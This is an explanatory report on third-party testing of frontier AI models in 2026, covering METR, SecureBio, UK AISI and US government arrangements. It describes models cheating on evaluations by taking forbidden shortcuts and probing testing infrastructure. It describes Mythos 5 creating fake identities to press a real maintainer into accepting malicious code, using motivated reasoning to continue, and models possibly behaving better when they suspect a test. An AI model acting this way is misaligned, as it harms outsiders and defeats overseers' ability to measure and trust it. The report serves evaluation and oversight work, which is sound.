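METR also objected to the threshold itself. AI could take over all the engineering, experiments and analysis while people still chose the direction of research. Progress might then speed up dramatically without full automation, so showing that a model cannot replace a researcher does not show that the risk is low. According to Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), by August the company had updated its threshold for automated AI research and was also asking whether AI had doubled the pace of its work.

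### Measuring acceleration inside Anthropic

METR had much better access for its next investigation. Between 12 August and 29 October 2026, it had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff working at Anthropic, and they conducted about 15 interviews, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They studied internal data on test scores, computing power, staff numbers and the use of AI. METR took no payment, though Anthropic supplied free use of its models for the work.

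In *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, Brinsa (2026) describes what this access revealed about the August Risk Report. In the public version, Anthropic put the speed-up from AI at less than double. In the private version, its central estimate was just under two, and it acknowledged that the true figure could plausibly be higher. The public statement was consistent with the central estimate but omitted how close that estimate was to two. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

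On 5 November, METR published its own estimate that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3. The main public evidence was that the scores of Anthropic's models on an index combining many tests had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate its recent gains, or the company may tune its models less closely to benchmarks than its competitors do.

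Even if progress had nearly doubled, AI might not have caused all of the increase. METR guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of it. If the pace rose from 1 to 1.9, 80% of the gain is 0.72, so AI would have raised the pace to about 1.7 times the old rate. The same calculation at the top of the confidence interval gives about 2.4, so Anthropic could have been on either side of a threshold of two.

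METR's staff differed in how they read the evidence. Most of the relevant researchers had leaned towards thinking that the models of mid-July were below the threshold. After reading the November assessment, Ajeya Cotra, who also works at METR, wrote that the threshold appeared to have "already been crossed" (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*). Timing could explain some of the difference, since the assessment covered another three months of progress.

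The access clearly mattered to the result. The scores of unreleased models made it much less plausible that progress had been steady apart from one sudden jump with the Mythos models. Mowshowitz notes that the public models alone could be read that way. He also says that METR's team had not expected substantial acceleration, which makes it less likely that they found what they were looking for. However, the team worked from records and interviews and, according to Brinsa, did not ask to try the unreleased models.

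Readers cannot check most of this because Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative, as METR disclosed in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic said it wanted to withhold confidential details that might help its competitors speed up their own work. That is a serious reason, especially in a report on accelerating AI research. METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, and said that much of the redacted evidence was open to several interpretations. A second team with only the public version could check METR's analysis of the index, but not whether METR had interpreted the rest correctly.

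### Why models are getting harder to rule out

In 2025 Anthropic could argue that Opus 4 was unreliable on tasks longer than tens of minutes, but that argument becomes harder to make as models improve. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, reported that models were quickly getting better at the skills that matter for AI research and that this progress was getting harder to measure. METR rates a task's difficulty by how long people take to finish it. In its original plot, the length of the tasks that the best models could complete doubled every four months, or grew eightfold a year, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises an article in MIT Technology Review. In the November update, METR added much longer tasks and found that some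 abilities were still improving exponentially.

A test can rule out a dangerous capability only if the model fails it, so METR needs longer tasks as models improve. An evaluator that recruits ten people to find out how long a 100-hour task takes has to pay for 1,000 hours of skilled work, and models may complete the task easily a few months later. METR anticipated this problem in its 2025 review, which recommended that Anthropic develop ways to estimate upper limits on the abilities of models that could handle tasks lasting tens or hundreds of hours. Benzinga (2026) reported that by August 2026 Anthropic had become less confident that AI had not doubled the company's pace of research, because its most concrete tests were no longer capturing improvements.

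METR's November update also included tasks that require judgement, on which models still did badly. Newsroom America describes two of them. In one, models designed new AI evaluations for METR's researchers, who considered none of them useful. In the other, models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

These failures are good evidence that the models could not yet replace a researcher who decides what to investigate. They are much weaker evidence that AI had not doubled the pace of research, because people could still make those decisions and leave the rest to AI, as METR had pointed out in May. Tests of judgement also depend on the opinions of their graders. Developers may soon have to make precautionary determinations about AI research, as they did about biology in 2025.

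### SecureBio's tests of GPT-5.6 Sol

OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol to a limited set of trusted organisations on 26 June 2026. SecureBio had tested the model beforehand and published its own account, *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026). A year earlier, the public learned of SecureBio's work on ChatGPT agent from OpenAI's model report.

SecureBio chose its own methods, though OpenAI suggested ways to draw out the model's best performance. OpenAI turned off the filters that block dangerous biological questions and provided a helpful-only version. SecureBio received several versions during testing and reported results for the one OpenAI said was representative of the planned release, so it had to trust OpenAI about which version customers would get.

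GPT-5.6 Sol scored higher than any human expert on each of SecureBio's four knowledge tests. The available scores are roughly comparable to those of GPT-5 from the previous summer.

| Test | GPT-5 (July 2025 version) | GPT-5.6 Sol | Average human expert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology | 41.4% | about 54% | 22.6% |
| Molecular biology | 48.0% | about 60% | 32.4% |
| World-Class Biology | 47.6% | about 68% | not given |

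Scores this high cannot help show that a model is below a threshold for helping novices, so SecureBio's practical tasks are more informative. In one, the model had to rebuild published biological AI tools from the papers describing them, and it recovered 82% of the original tools' performance on average. In another, it had to design DNA sequences that would get past suppliers' screening of orders. The helpful-only version found a method that evaded one commercial screening program in the large majority of attempts. In May 2025, none of the Claude models Anthropic tested had fully completed a SecureBio task of this kind.

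SecureBio added that the method was already known and would be inconvenient for an attacker to use. The version with its trained refusals intact declined the task. But without OpenAI's filters, it occasionally included potentially hazardous information in other answers, such as an analysis of how different mutations might affect a virus's potential to cause a pandemic. SecureBio's specialists concluded that the model could give experts meaningful help with work that has both peaceful and harmful uses, although it still needed human judgement.

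The most critical result concerned GPT-5.6 Sol's safeguards. After the limited release, SecureBio gave the model harmless, ambiguous and high-risk biological requests. The model refused 66% of the high-risk ones, while the best systems refuse more than 90%. It answered 99% of the harmless requests correctly, so OpenAI had largely avoided blocking legitimate users.

SecureBio's summary does not make clear whether OpenAI's filters were active during this test. SecureBio attributes the best systems' results to trained refusals combined with filters. If it tested GPT-5.6 Sol with both, the result shows a serious weakness in the product. If the filters were still off for SecureBio, the 66% reflects only the model's own refusals, and comparing it with the best systems would be unfair to OpenAI. The summary includes no response from OpenAI that settles this.

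SecureBio and OpenAI may also disagree about what is dangerous. SecureBio used its own requests, whereas UK AISI had worked from OpenAI's list when it attacked ChatGPT agent. OpenAI may therefore have decided to allow some of the requests that GPT-5.6 Sol answered.

The result came too late to affect OpenAI's decision to release the model to its first users. The limited release reduced the immediate danger because OpenAI had chosen those users, and it gave the company time to strengthen the safeguards before a wider release.

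### What the companies can remove or delay

The terms of METR's work changed considerably in a year.

| METR's publication | The developer's control over the text | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Review of the Opus 4 sabotage report, October 2025 | Review before publication | No changes |
| Review of the case on automated research, May 2026 | Redaction and veto | Neither used |
| Review of the case on misalignment, 20 October 2026 | Redaction and veto | Neither used, minor changes after feedback |
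| Assessment of acceleration, 5 November 2026 | Redaction of non-public information | Most of the key evidence removed |

METR had also tried a different arrangement in the pilot that produced its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which covered risks from several companies' internal use of AI. The companies had no right to approve the report. METR called this a meaningful improvement but cautioned that it had not designed the pilot to provide robust accountability.

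A company's veto can influence a review even if the company never uses it, because evaluators may soften their criticism to avoid one. METR's May review was harsh enough that such softening seems unlikely there. For the October review, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) stated in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that they had not changed any conclusions during the publication process. But they had worked only from Anthropic's internal report and described their review as relatively lightweight, so there was less secret information to remove. The November assessment drew on far more confidential data and had far more of its evidence removed. With better access, evaluators may reach more reliable conclusions that readers are less able to check.

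Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026) that it had given six METR staff access similar to an employee's. It compared them to the examiners that bank regulators station inside large banks. Anthropic cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators get less access and more limited rights to publish. Unlike bank examiners, who have a regulator's legal powers, METR depends on an agreement with the company. Brinsa notes that Anthropic could decline individual requests for information during the autumn assessment.

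Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, an internal body, could have requested an external review of the August Risk Report, but had not done so when Mowshowitz (2026) discussed the report in *Anthropic Risk Report*. METR reviewed parts of the report anyway, but not the sections on chemical and biological weapons, an area in which it had previously said it lacked expertise.

OpenAI announced its own arrangements in mid-November, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. It had reached agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce (which develops tools for examining AI systems) and Goodfire (which studies the internal workings of models). Each organisation works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

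Using four organisations with different methods makes it less likely that all of them will miss the same problem. But an agreed scope can stop evaluators from asking a question they would have chosen. New models also appear every few months, so if OpenAI asked an assessor to wait three months, the report might describe a model that the company had already replaced. Readers could at least judge these limits if every assessor disclosed them, as METR did in November.

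### The dismissals at OpenAI

A month before those agreements, on 9 October, OpenAI announced that it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. The Associated Press reported in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) that OpenAI called the matter a "breach of trust" and said an investigation had found that the three broke its policies on handling sensitive information. The researchers disputed this and accused the company of putting its interests before safety.

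The disagreement partly concerned METR. Korbak reported being told that the problem was the manner of communicating with METR, and replied that talking to METR was part of the job. The three wrote in a letter that they feared OpenAI's communications about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement on safety. The company said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

Both accounts could be partly true, because an employee whose job includes talking to an evaluator can still break a rule about what to share or how. To judge whether the dismissals were justified, an outsider would need to know what information the researchers passed on, what OpenAI's rules allowed, and whether the company enforced those rules consistently.

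The dismissals, whatever the reason for them, could make it harder for evaluators to learn from staff. In its 2025 review, METR found the most important error by questioning Anthropic's first answer, and it wanted private interviews so that employees could contradict their employer. It also asked whether anyone had made a whistleblowing complaint about the sabotage report or the evidence behind it. Anthropic replied that it had received no reports of non-compliance related to sabotage, but that is reassuring only if employees believe they can raise a concern without losing their jobs.

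## The UK AI Security Institute and the Claude Mythos models, 2026

In 2025, the public learned most of what UK AISI had found about new models from the companies that made them. In April 2026, the institute published its own scores for Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had kept from general release because of the model's skill at hacking. By September, UK AISI had also had to explain why a later Mythos model attacked strangers on the internet during one of its tests. Anthropic had by then released another Mythos model without giving it to the institute first.

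### What the first tests showed

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April. Anthropic considered the model so dangerous that it launched an initiative worth more than $100 million to secure critical software, according to Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped*. In its model report, Anthropic covered hacking separately from its thresholds for weapons and autonomy. UK AISI's results could therefore be used to check Anthropic's reason for restricting the model, but they did not directly show whether it had reached those thresholds.

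UK AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* describes two kinds of test. One is capture-the-flag challenges, in which a model has to break into a system and retrieve a hidden piece of text. Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time on expert-level challenges, which no model could complete before April 2025.

These challenges test one skill at a time, so UK AISI also built cyber ranges, simulated networks in which a model must link many steps into a complete attack. One range, The Last Ones, has 32 steps, from first reconnaissance to full control of a company's network. UK AISI estimates that a person would need 20 hours to finish it. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish it, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed an average of 22 steps, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6.

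Mythos Preview's three successes in ten attempts are strong evidence that it could carry out such an attack, but they give only a rough idea of how reliably. Its true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 7% to 65%. The model was also still making progress when it reached UK AISI's limit of 100 million tokens (the words and word fragments that a model processes), so an attacker who let it run longer might do better.

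The range was easier than a real target in some important ways. It had no active defenders and did not penalize the model for setting off alarms. UK AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended company networks once given access, but could not say whether the model could attack well-defended ones. The model failed to complete a second range, Cooling Tower, which focuses on industrial control systems. It got stuck in the ordinary IT part, so the failure is little evidence about its ability to attack industrial equipment.

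A month later, UK AISI tested a newer version of the model. *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (Shah, 2026) quotes the institute's results.

| Cyber range | Mythos Preview, April | Newer version, May |
|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | 3 of 10 attempts | 6 of 10 attempts |
| Cooling Tower | Not completed | 3 of 10 attempts |

Chance could easily explain the difference on The Last Ones, but no model had completed Cooling Tower before. These appear to be UK AISI's latest published range results for a Claude model.

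The tests support Anthropic's view that Mythos Preview was a large advance. They less strongly support the idea that it was uniquely dangerous, because OpenAI's GPT-5.5 soon became the second model to complete one of the ranges. According to Epoch AI, sceptics similarly argued that GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview on a number of hacking benchmarks and that its launch had not led to a catastrophe. The lack of a catastrophe in the first months is somewhat reassuring, but attackers may need longer to learn how to use a new tool.

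UK AISI also compared the results with a longer trend. In November 2025 it had estimated that models' cyber capabilities were doubling every eight months, and by February 2026 it had shortened this to 4.7 months, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack*. These rates amount to almost threefold and almost sixfold growth a year. Both Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 were well above the faster trend, though UK AISI could not tell whether this was a single jump or the start of a new trend. No company could have published this comparison from its own tests alone, because it requires giving several developers' models the same tasks over several years.

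### Why cheating makes a score hard to read

In July, UK AISI reported that models often broke the rules of its hacking tests. *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* defines cheating as a forbidden or out-of-scope action that a model takes as a shortcut to its goal. A model might search the web for the solution, probe the testing software for the answer, or attack a computer outside the exercise.

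All five models that UK AISI examined tried to cheat in some runs, although nobody had prompted them to. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) gives the rates over 475 runs per model. GPT-5.4 tried to cheat in 14.1% of runs, GPT-5.6 Sol in 12.6%, GPT-5.5 in 11.4% and Claude Opus 4.7 in 9.1%. Mythos Preview had the lowest rate, 7.8%, or about 37 runs. The true rates may be higher, because the AI monitor that UK AISI used to find the attempts may have missed some.

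Suppose a model finds 73 of 100 flags but gets eight by looking up the answer. Its score without cheating would be between 65 and 73, because it might have solved some of the eight legitimately. Cheating can also make a model look weaker than it is. A model that breaks into the scoring software has shown hacking skill, and a tester who marks the run as a failure discards that evidence. A company deciding whether a model has reached a threshold therefore has to know how the model got its score.

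UK AISI staff manually review the transcripts behind every capability result the institute publishes. As far as the institute knows, no published score includes a successful cheat. Mythos Preview's 73% score is therefore probably sound, but that depends on reviewers having recognised every improper shortcut.

The models' own accounts were of little use in finding the cheating. When UK AISI asked them afterwards, they described their cheating as wrong less than half the time, and they often had not mentioned it in their written reasoning. Checking by hand takes time that outside testers may not have before a release. UK AISI wrote that cheating had significantly affected METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol and can, in the worst case, invalidate an evaluation.

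In one test, UK AISI accidentally set a task that was impossible to solve. The model ran code on an outside service to try to get into UK AISI's evaluation infrastructure, which set off a security alert. The attempt did no damage, and UK AISI strengthened its security afterwards.

### The July incident and UK AISI's credibility

UK AISI published that account on 21 July. Four days later, agents in another of its hacking tests began to act against real people and organisations. UK AISI's *Incident Report* describes the most serious case, in which Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into a public open-source project. The model created several fake identities and used them to press the project's maintainer to approve the code. The maintainer refused, and UK AISI has found no evidence that any of the agents' actions caused harm.

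The institute had run the test 122 times with seven models. It found improper actions in 10 runs, nine of them among the 43 with Mythos 5 and one among the 35 with GPT-5.6 Sol. None of the agents broke out of the test environment. The institute had given them open internet access and switched off the developers' cyber safeguards to measure the models' full capabilities.

UK AISI acknowledged several mistakes. In some runs, a faulty prompt made the task appear impossible to solve within the rules. Nobody had told the agents to leave outsiders alone. The test had no live monitoring, so staff noticed the problem only on 28 July, when general security monitoring picked up data leaving through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. UK AISI also admitted it had been too slow to reconsider open internet access as models became more capable.

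That last mistake is the hardest to excuse, because the case in the cheating report had already involved a misconfigured task, a persistent model, internet access and a security alert. The incident also damaged the institute's standing as a tester more than an ordinary security failure would have, since developers give it versions of their models without the usual safeguards and have to trust it to contain them.

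UK AISI handled the aftermath better. It stopped the runs within an hour of the alert, published its account a week later and said it intended to have METR carry out an independent review. It also scanned about 40,000 transcripts of earlier tests for similar behaviour it might have missed, according to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*. Few of the companies' own determinations have included as much detail about testers' mistakes.

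The institute now requires staff to justify internet access for each test, and it has been adding live monitoring and checks that a task can be solved as intended. These changes make testing safer but could make new scores harder to compare with old ones, because a model that cannot freely download tools may do worse on a range than an equally capable model did in May. UK AISI says it wants network controls that keep the tests realistic, but a real attacker would not face such controls.

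### Two explanations of the attack

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), published on 31 August, first points out that UK AISI had "deliberately" given Mythos 5 internet access for the test. Anthropic was poorly placed to criticise this harshly, because in July it had disclosed three incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during its own cybersecurity evaluations. In those incidents, a misconfiguration had given the models internet access.

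Open internet access explains how Mythos 5 could attack the maintainer, but not why it did. UK AISI noted that agents sometimes behaved this way even when they had the instructions they needed to solve the task properly. On 23 October it published a longer investigation, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly et al., 2026). During the original test, Mythos 5 had described the people it was attacking as simulated characters, and the researchers wanted to know whether that was an honest mistake.

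The researchers recreated the moment before the attack in a simulation. In long tasks, a model periodically summarises its earlier work so that it can continue. The researchers edited that summary to make it clearer that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise. After 16 such edits, Mythos 5 still continued the attack in every run. When they asked it directly, it usually answered correctly that the attack would harm a real person. When they added a section telling it not to attack, it continued in 3 of 25 runs.

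Mythos 5 also gave poor reasons for believing that the maintainer was simulated. It often cited a project file meant for an AI coding assistant, although many human developers use such assistants. In 12% of its answers, it treated the date, 2026, as a sign that the environment was artificial, although the date was correct. Every clearly invalid reason the researchers found supported the conclusion that allowed the model to continue. Järviniemi and colleagues call this "motivated reasoning" and suspect that training had favoured models that finish their tasks, but they didn't have enough information about Anthropic's training to confirm this.

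Anthropic published its own analysis, *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), on the same day. The company had previously emphasised only the test conditions, but Arghire (2026) reports in *Mythos 5 Ignored Real-World Harm in July Attack* that it also called the model's behaviour severe. The company and the institute had shared their findings as they worked, and both concluded that Mythos 5 was the most aggressive model they had tested.

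The UK AI Security Institute tested eight models on 100 simulated hacking challenges, running each challenge several times, and counted how often the models tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports disagreement over whether newer models behaved better because of improved training or because they were aware of being evaluated.

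| Model | Runs | Tried to deliver malicious code |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 500 | 60% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 300 | 32% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 200 | 8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 500 | 7% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 500 | 1% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 300 | 0.3% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 300 | 0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 500 | 0% |

Mythos 5.1 made the attempt in only one of its 300 runs, a far lower rate than Mythos 5's. UK AISI could not confidently attribute this improvement to better training, because the newer Claude models much more often suspected that their alignment was being tested. Mythos 5 had considered this in only 2% of its runs. UK AISI did not claim that awareness of being tested explained all of the improvement.

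GPT-5.5 and Opus 5.5 both scored zero, but GPT-5.5's usual reason for not attacking was that it faced practical obstacles, while Opus 5.5's was that an attack would be harmful or outside its task. GPT-6 Astra correctly stated in 89% of its runs that its tool results were fabricated, so it might act differently on the real internet. UK AISI also used Claude Opus 5 to run the simulations and classify the results, so its check on Anthropic's models relied partly on an Anthropic model.

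The incidents did lead Anthropic to raise its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from "very low" to "low" in the model report for Mythos 5.1. It attributed the change to greater uncertainty after recent disclosures about models' behaviour in cybersecurity evaluations, which included its own incidents and UK AISI's. The institute's failed hacking test contributed to that uncertainty, although the institute had not been trying to test for misalignment.

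### Mythos 5.1 and the request from Washington

Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 on 1 September without submitting it to UK AISI, the first time it had bypassed the institute before releasing a model. Following the Financial Times, *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute* (Jones, 2026) reports that only US organisations had received the model. Anthropic had written that the model was "only available to a set of US organisations" and that the company was working with the US government to widen access as quickly as possible.

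This only partly explains the omission. Mythos 5.1 and Claude Fable 5.1 are the same model with different safeguards, and Anthropic put Fable 5.1 on general release the same day. Restricting access to Mythos 5.1 reduced the danger from the version with fewer safeguards, but people with access to Fable 5.1 still depended on Anthropic's account of what the underlying model could do and how well the extra safeguards worked.

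Other outsiders did examine the model. METR's test results, for example, were consistent with Anthropic's view that the risk from automated AI research was low. But Anthropic also concluded, "with some uncertainty", that the model was below its CB-2 threshold for help with novel weapons. METR lacks the expertise to check that claim, so UK AISI's opinion would have been especially useful.

UK AISI also lost the chance to influence the safeguards before release. eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* reports that in 2025 government researchers received Anthropic's systems at several stages of development, along with internal security information and early versions of its safeguards. Testers who get a model after launch can still find weaknesses, but users may already have found them.

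The British government's public response was mild. The Cabinet Office told Jones that UK AISI "continues to collaborate closely with industry partners, including Anthropic", and did not criticise the company or say when the institute would receive the model. But *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* (Kelly, 2026) describes fears of a growing "protectionist" trend among US developers. In June, the US government had temporarily restricted exports of Mythos 5 and Fable 5, which cut off foreign users.

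A fuller explanation emerged after 22 September, when Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) relays a Politico report that the White House had asked both companies not to share the models with UK AISI until US authorities had tested them. The request reportedly came from the Office of the National Cyber Director. A senior US official defended it by saying "they're American companies" and said the policy applied to every new frontier model. Neither company had answered Kelly's questions when the article was published.

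Given the official's statement, the same policy probably affected Mythos 5.1, but Anthropic has not confirmed this. There is little evidence for another possible reason, the July incident, which happened only five weeks before the release. Neither Anthropic nor the official mentioned it, and UK AISI tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in the week of that model's release, although OpenAI rated Astra as Critical in cybersecurity. If the incident had made developers distrust the institute, OpenAI would have had good reason to withhold Astra as well.

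The Astra test also complicates the official's account. If the policy covered every new model, US testers must have finished with Astra before UK AISI received it, or the government must have made an exception. The request as Politico described it would delay British testing without prohibiting it, but even a short delay matters if the company releases the model during that time.

UK AISI could not insist on seeing the models, because its access depended on agreement. The institute described its work with Anthropic and OpenAI in 2025 as ["voluntary collaborations"]. The British and American institutes had signed an agreement in April 2024 to test models jointly and share access to them, but this did not prevent the exclusion in September 2026. UK AISI could lose access even with a good record as a tester and good relations with both companies, because another government could ask them to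 withhold a model.

### What access UK AISI had regained by December

UK AISI later tested some of the models it had missed. By 23 October it had run Mythos 5.1 and Opus 5.5 in its simulated hacking challenges, with their cyber safeguards switched off and full access to their written reasoning. Anthropic does not give ordinary customers either kind of access, so it must have been cooperating closely with the institute again within two months of releasing Mythos 5.1.

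The timing still reduced the value of the work. UK AISI's results for Mythos 5.1 would have been useful evidence about Anthropic's decision on 1 September to raise its estimate of the risk from misalignment, but they appeared more than seven weeks later.

It is much less clear whether the institute had regained access to models before their release. Anthropic released Mythos 5.2 on 9 November, and neither the company nor UK AISI appears to have announced that the institute tested it first. By mid-November, UK AISI had listed a published evaluation of GPT-6 Astra, dated 28 September, but none of Mythos 5.2, GPT-6 Sol or GPT-6 Luna. These gaps are only weak evidence that access was still restricted, because UK AISI does not publish all its tests and sometimes takes weeks to write them up.

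For Mythos 5.2, the public therefore had mainly Anthropic's own account of the behaviour that had caused trouble in July. The company reported that the model was less prone to escape its test environment in controlled tests (Kovacs, 2026, *Anthropic Rolls Out Mythos 5.2 With Improved Bug Hunting, Fewer Sandbox Escapes*). UK AISI had raised a doubt about such results weeks earlier, when it could not tell whether Mythos 5.1 had become safer or had become better at recognising a test.

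## US government testing: from CAISI agreements to a confidential framework

The White House asked that American authorities test new models before Britain did. This gave US officials an early look at the models, but they have published very little of what they found. Until June 2026, CAISI, the testing body in the Commerce Department, did most of this work. That month, officials reportedly told CAISI to stop publishing its reviews, and President Trump ordered a second, classified testing process for hacking ability. The rules of that process are secret too, so the public usually cannot find out whether the US government agrees with a developer's threshold decision.

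### Testing by agreement

CAISI gets access to unreleased American models through voluntary agreements. The first were with Anthropic and OpenAI, which agreed to give the government access to major new models before and after release. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), these agreements did not provide for public transparency about the tests and left out other frontier developers.

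The second gap narrowed in May 2026, when the Commerce Department announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) called this a sharp change for an administration that had favoured rapid innovation without guardrails. But Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* reports that the department removed the description of the new agreements from its website later that month without explanation.

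The public has learned about CAISI's tests in very different ways.

| Model | Date | What became public |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1 | Late 2024 | The US and UK institutes' own joint results |
| Claude Opus 4 | May 2025 | That the institutes had tested it, without their findings on its capabilities |
| ChatGPT agent | July to September 2025 | Two security flaws, described by OpenAI |
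| GPT-5 | August 2025 | That CAISI had tested its biological and chemical capabilities, without results |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | February 2026 | That it kept making progress on hard cyber tasks over tens of hours |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | May 2026 | CAISI's own evaluation |
| Kimi K3 | July 2026 | A preliminary assessment by CAISI and UK AISI |

In the four American cases from 2025 and 2026, readers never learned whether CAISI agreed with the developer about a capability threshold. CAISI was more open about the two Chinese models, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Kimi K3, probably in part because anyone can download them, so it did not need the developers' cooperation or have to promise confidentiality in return.

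### Executive Order 14409

Trump signed the order on 2 June 2026. Cameron (2026), in *Trump’s new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration’s stance*, described it as a fundamental shift from a hands-off approach. The text, published as the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), sets out a voluntary process:

1. The Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) develop a classified benchmark of hacking ability and a threshold above which a model is a "covered frontier model".
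2. A developer can ask the government whether a model it is working on qualifies. The director of the NSA decides, after consulting other officials.
3. If the model qualifies, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners".
4. The developer and the government choose those partners together, partly to help protect critical infrastructure.

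Under the order, the 30 days are counted back from a model's release to trusted partners, though news reports often described them as a period before wider release. If a company planned to give a model to banks and power companies on 1 October and to the public on 1 November, the government could have it from 1 September, two months before the public. The order sets no minimum, so a company could also offer only three days.

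An earlier draft allowed 90 days, according to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. Thirty days should be enough to run a prepared set of hacking tests but may be too short to investigate a surprising result, given that METR needed more than two months to review Anthropic's argument about sabotage by Claude Opus 4.

The order gives the government no power to block a release. It states that nothing in its section on frontier models authorises a mandatory licence or permit. If the NSA thought a model was too dangerous to release and the developer disagreed, the developer could release it without breaking the order.

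The government's threshold is also separate from the ones in developers' safety frameworks. OpenAI could treat a model as High in cybersecurity while the NSA left it off its list, and both could be right under their own definitions. An outsider would need to see both definitions to know whether they disagreed, and the NSA's is classified. The order's benchmark also covers only hacking, so it cannot confirm or correct the precautionary determinations about biology that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google made in 2025.

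The order does not name CAISI. It gives the Commerce Department a consulting role in designing the process, through the director of NIST, CAISI's parent agency. But neither the department nor the NIST director is among the officials the NSA director must consult about which models to cover. The Brennan Center, a legal policy institute, doubted that CISA could do its share. The administration had cut CISA's staff by a third and forced out nearly all its senior career officials. If CISA is too weak to contribute much, the NSA will have even more influence over the tests.

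The Congressional Research Service also noted that major developers might decline to take part, that the definition of a covered model might be too narrow, and that the review might be too short to find the risks. It warned that collecting sensitive details about many models in federal systems would give attackers a new target.

### Pressure outside the order

The government soon showed that it could influence releases without a licensing system. In June it imposed export controls on Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5, citing national security. Anthropic said it would disable both models for all customers, as *Anthropic suspends top AI models after U.S. export control order* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reported on 13 June. *US to lift export controls on key Anthropic models* (Kelley and DiMolfetta, 2026) reported that the Commerce Department had agreed to lift the controls by 1 July.

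This did not contradict Executive Order 14409. The order's clause against licensing applies only to what officials can do under that section, and a later clause preserves agencies' existing legal powers, including export controls.

Officials dealt with OpenAI more informally. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (25 June 2026) reports that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick discussed GPT-5.6 with OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. Axios' source said that Lutnick wanted to be sure all relevant parts of the government had "tested and approved the model", and that the government had intervened because the model had "Mythos-like" capability. On 26 June, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol only to a limited set of trusted organisations.

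In both cases, the government affected who could use a model, which few outside evaluators had managed to do. But the public did not get the evidence behind either intervention, so it could not tell whether the government had found something the developers had missed. Companies may also see cooperation as less voluntary after June, because they now know that the government inviting them to share a model can also restrict their exports.

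### The halt to CAISI's reports

On 9 June, a week after Trump signed the order, Amrith Ramkumar reported in the Wall Street Journal that the White House was reining in CAISI. According to Gizmodo's summary of the story, unnamed sources said officials including Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, had directed CAISI to pause its public reports on models while the administration put the order into effect. The sources expected CAISI to continue its tests and share the results within the government.

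The Journal's sources also described a disagreement within the administration, where some officials thought the order gave a new group work that CAISI was already doing. In the reply the newspaper quoted, White House spokeswoman Liz Huston neither confirmed nor denied the halt, but said that carrying out the president's AI agenda was a "whole-of-government effort".

Senator Ted Budd, a Republican, objected in a 26 June letter to Cairncross and the White House science adviser. Budd (2026) praised the NSA's expertise but asked them to let CAISI publish its research "to the extent possible", because open findings help other researchers and companies. He also read the order as letting the NSA director decide when the government should share its new assessments with developers and researchers. On that reading, a developer might not see everything the government had learned about its own model.

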